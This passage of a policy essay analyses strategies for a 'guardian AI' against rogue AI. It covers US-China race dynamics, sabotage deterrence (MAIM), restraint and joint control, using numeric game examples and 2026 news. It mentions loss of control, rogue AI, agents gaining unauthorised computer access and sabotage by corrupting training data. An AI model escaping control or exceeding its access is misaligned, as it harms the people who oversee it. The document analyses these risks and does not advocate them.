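| One-time lock | Leader 9, rival 2 | Leader 4.5, rival 2.5 |
| Permanent lead | Leader 8, rival 4 | Leader 6.2, rival 4.3 |
| No guardian | Leader 6, rival 6 | |

The rival does better by resisting under both plans. A leader that expects an attack would rather have no guardian than attempt the lock. It gains a little from a permanent lead, but only for a while. After 20 years, the chance that the rival has caught up is 64%, and the leader's score falls to 5.7 even if protection costs no more than before. An attack on the lock is useless once the leader has finished, but the rival can keep stealing for as long as the lead lasts.

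These scores leave out rogue AI, which threatens both states and is the reason for building a guardian. If the rival is afraid enough of a world without a guardian, today's balance may be worth only 4 to it. An attack is then worth 1.5, less than the 2 it gets by accepting the lock, and it also has nothing to gain by ending the leader's permanent lead. A rival's reaction to a guardian may therefore depend on how seriously it takes the danger of rogue AI.

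A company that wants to stay ahead cannot expect foreign governments to treat its guardian as a private matter. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest cite a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a program built by Alphabet-owned DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The researchers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power.

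### The durable advantage and the healthy lead

Some people hope that one side can win without a fight. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei imagined democracies using their AI superiority to gain a "durable advantage", possibly leading to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in the same year that the United States build a "healthy lead" and then, once it was clear that it would win decisively, offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept non-proliferation and safety rules, and the United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.

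Amadori and colleagues distinguish the dominance doctrine from two others. Supporters of the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of advanced AI, while supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without upsetting the balance of power. Amadori and colleagues class Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's proposals as a milder version of the dominance doctrine, in which a coalition of democracies stays ahead and uses diplomatic pressure instead of a disabling strike. They write that people who favour this version rarely predict with confidence that the democracies will win, but present it as the course that gives the best chance.

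Amodei's proposal is closer to the maintained-lead view, because he describes autocracies continuing to exist and democracies staying strong enough to resist them. Aschenbrenner's is a head-start plan, in which the leader uses its advantage once to obtain an agreement. He also wants the leader to be able to "cash in" part of its lead to make its own AI safe. But under the window condition, the leader needs much of its lead time to stop rivals and set up monitoring, which leaves less for safety work.

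An offer like Aschenbrenner's could work in the example. If life under the lock were worth more than 3 to the rival, it would do better not to attack. Suppose the promised deal is worth 4 if the leader keeps its word and 2 if it does not. The rival should accept if it thinks the leader is more likely than not to keep its word.

The offer is hard to time. Aschenbrenner wants it to prevent a last-ditch military attempt to stop the American project, but would make it only once the other side could see that it had lost. The rival would have had good reason to attack well before then. An earlier offer would be safer, but the leader would have less to bargain with.

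Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also object, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without a Chinese preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting its rules or disarm it at an acceptable cost. They say he also assumed that the American government would care about a safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home as easily as it could protect the country from dictators abroad. For a guardian AI, this last problem would be worst under a permanent lead, because every later government would inherit the same power.

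### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states would not wait for the outcome of such a bid. Any state that tries to gain a monopoly on advanced AI can expect its rivals to disable the project, which deters every state from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

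A rival could begin by spying, then covertly degrade a training run, for instance by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. It could go on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then to missiles, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would be very hard to enlarge later.

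A guardian that kept growing would need more chips and power every year, so it would soon outgrow a buried site, and rivals could attack the new construction. A guardian built for a single lock might fit into one site, but rivals could attack during the years of digging. In the example, if better sabotage raised the chance of stopping the lock from 50% to 80%, the leader's score would fall from 4.5 to 3.6.

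A rival would also find it hard to tell a guardian from a bid for domination, because a system that can shut down every dangerous AI project can shut down the rival's projects too. MAIM would therefore discourage most attempts to build a guardian alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the resulting standoff might postpone superintelligence and prevent many accidents, but they don't intend it to last for decades.

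Rendall and his co-authors are unsure whether states would go to war over a rival's AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage may not work, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless activity. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and his colleagues think a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Much of the world also depends on Taiwan for advanced chips, and an AI race would make the dispute over the island more dangerous.

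I think covert sabotage is much more likely than missiles, since it costs less and the victim may mistake it for an ordinary fault. In the example, if an attack cost the rival 0.5 instead of 1.5, it would be worth attempting even if the rival thought the chance of being locked out was only slightly above 25%. But sabotage probably becomes less useful as dangerous systems need fewer chips, because smaller sites are harder to find.

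### Why a race might defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a national race to superintelligence is extremely dangerous under the assumptions of people who want one. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival.

Some argue that the United States faces a dilemma. If China can steal American research and models, it can keep pace, and if it can't, it has a reason to attack before the American project succeeds. Strict security makes theft harder, but concentrating the project at a few closed sites makes it easier to destroy in one attack. Theft is the main risk for a plan to maintain a lead, while attack is the main risk for a plan that relies on a one-time head start.

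A state could avoid both only if its rivals did not know what superintelligence could do, did not know about the project, or thought they could still win. Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy unlikely because of the energy, supplies and staff such a project needs. If the rivals still expect to win, the race must be close, and the leader has no spare time to make its system safe. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which states that were falling behind regularly turned to military conflict.

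Two other dangers remain even if nobody attacks. People could lose control of the system, which Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, think is more likely when AI improves very fast. If the system stays under control, the few people in charge of it would have as large an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each side enough confidence to hold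 back.

The result depends heavily on the reward for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be at least 50% sure that the other would not race before agreeing to hold back. If it were above 10, both would race whatever they expected the other to do, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A leader that trusted its guardian would expect a high reward from racing alone, because it would no longer fear losing control of its own system. Progress on making guardians safe could therefore make an agreement harder to keep, unless all sides shared that progress.

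Katzke and Futerman also show how a state that fears for its survival might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built, but that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States does not. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. Inspections are meant to prevent this by convincing the United States that the 20% estimate is too high.

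Arms control inspections have often failed because a state that reveals enough to prove its compliance may also reveal its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this would be less of a problem for an agreement on superintelligence, since the largest data centres are easy to see and states could keep them apart from military computing. They acknowledge that this may change if developers learn to train across many sites or need much less computing power. Such an agreement would prohibit any guardian that was itself a superintelligence. The states would have to use weaker systems to guard against rogue AI, or build the guardian together.

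### Promising not to use the advantage

Patell and Guest consider what a leader could do if it went ahead. They use "trampling" to mean using a decisive advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" to mean a strategy of not doing this even when it would be easy. Restraint reduces the risk of war only if rivals believe the leader will follow it.

Rivals are probably uncertain whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain one, and whether it would then trample them. This uncertainty makes war much less attractive. In the example, the rival attacks only if it thinks its chance of being locked out is above 75%. If it gives each of the three questions an even chance, the overall chance is 12.5%. If the leader gets close enough to success to raise the first two to 90% each, the overall chance is still only about 40%, as long as the rival gives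 trampling an even chance. If the rival becomes 95% sure that the leader would trample it, the overall chance rises to 77% and it attacks. The rival's view of the leader's intentions therefore matters more as a lock gets nearer.

Two problems make these intentions hard to prove. The "power shift problem" is that a promise made today may mean little once its maker is far stronger, since even an aggressive state would promise restraint until it had the advantage and then break its word. The "type shift problem" is that governments change, and a sincere leader cannot commit his successors. Public promises are especially weak, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited.

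A stronger method is to make trampling difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For a guardian, this might mean building a system that can disable AI projects but cannot attack a government or its army. The rival would need some way to inspect the system, and the abilities the guardian needs to disable AI projects, such as breaking into computers, could easily be used for such attacks too. Patell and Guest argue only that restraint should be compared with other strategies, not that it is necessarily the best one.

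Patell and Guest point out that rivals may need less reassurance if they expect the advantage to be temporary. Suppose the rival in the example expects to regain its old position halfway through the period it cares about. It then loses 2 from the lock instead of 4. An attack with an even chance of success would recover only 1 on average, which is less than the 1.5 the rival would lose by attacking. This favours a guardian with a short term over one that claims permanent control. But the rival would have to believe that the guardian will hand over control, and a temporary guardian protects people only until its term ends.

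### Several powers, one guardian

A third possibility is that several powers share the guardian's role, so that none of them needs a lead over the others. They could run one guardian together, much as the Baruch plan proposed international control of atomic energy, or each could run its own and let the others inspect it. Hendrycks et al. suggest joint off-switches, and Rendall et al. review proposals for an international agency or a single international research project. Under the MIRI draft agreement, the United States and China would also share enforcement, though without a guardian AI.

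Joint control would remove the rival's main reason to attack, because nobody would be locked out. The partners would still need enough of an advantage over rogue AI to find and stop it in time, and they would face the same choice between a guardian that stops improving and one that keeps improving.

Shared control of the guardian could fail through deadlock. If the guardian may act only when every partner agrees, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing in time, it will act in time 81% of the time with two partners and only 59% with five. Letting any partner act alone would prevent deadlock, but then any of them could misuse the guardian. If each of five partners has its own off-switch, and a 2% chance a year of using it for a bad reason, there is nearly a 10% chance a year that at least one of them will.

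A partner could also leave. If it took a copy of the guardian's weights, the others would have no time lead with which to stop it. Even a partner that stayed might secretly use what it learned to improve its own systems. Keeping the weights in a form that no single partner can use would help prevent theft, but it would not stop a partner from copying the methods.

Equal control is also a problem when one country is behind the other in AI. Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average, so China could hold a veto over a guardian that its experts did not fully understand. It might suspect that the Americans had hidden something in it. The United States could remove that suspicion by sharing its technology, but VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Trump does not want to share the American lead.

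If the partners trusted one another completely, everyone else would have reason to worry. Two or three governments that shared a guardian could use it to dominate their own citizens and the rest of the world, and no rival would be strong enough to stop them.

### Pacing and talking in 2026

In September 2026, two years after writing about a durable advantage, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it moves, and for global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and promised to do the same. Neither promise limits how fast a company may improve its models.

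Trump did not support slowing down. Rendall and his co-authors quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was ahead and would stay ahead. They think such talk could start the race it describes. They see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, which does not look like consistent racing either.

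The effect of pacing on leads depends on who slows down. Suppose capability doubles every four months and the leader is four months ahead, so it is twice as capable as the follower. If everyone slowed on the same day to one doubling a year, the leader would stay twice as capable, but the follower would need 12 months instead of four to reach the leader's current level. The leader would have three times as long to carry out a lock, and a follower that suspected such a plan might refuse to sign a pacing agreement.

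If only the leader slowed down, the follower would catch up in six months. At the same speeds, Chinese developers seven months behind would catch up in ten and a half months. An agreement limited to American companies would therefore end the United States' lead in under a year unless China's developers also slowed down. The fairest version might be a speed limit for whoever is at the frontier, which would let followers catch up and then apply to them too. Nobody would then have the lead that either plan for a single guardian needs, but the limit would suit a joint guardian.

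The United States and China have begun with something smaller. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both statements. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments said the next exchange would take place by the end of November.

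In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that work on the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". During the Cold War, the United States decided to share with the Soviet Union its technology for preventing unauthorised nuclear launches. Exchanging these practices could similarly make both sides safer without giving away the most valuable secrets, and would probably leave the American lead almost unchanged.

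The incident channel would not affect leads either, but it could shorten the time needed to find a rogue AI that crossed a border. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. A government can't warn of an incident it doesn't know about, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that a company can be slow to notice what its own agents are doing.

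Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that current relations allow. According to VOA, he said that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. A larger American lead might not make talks easier, because China would have more reason to consider sabotage if it gave up hope of catching up.
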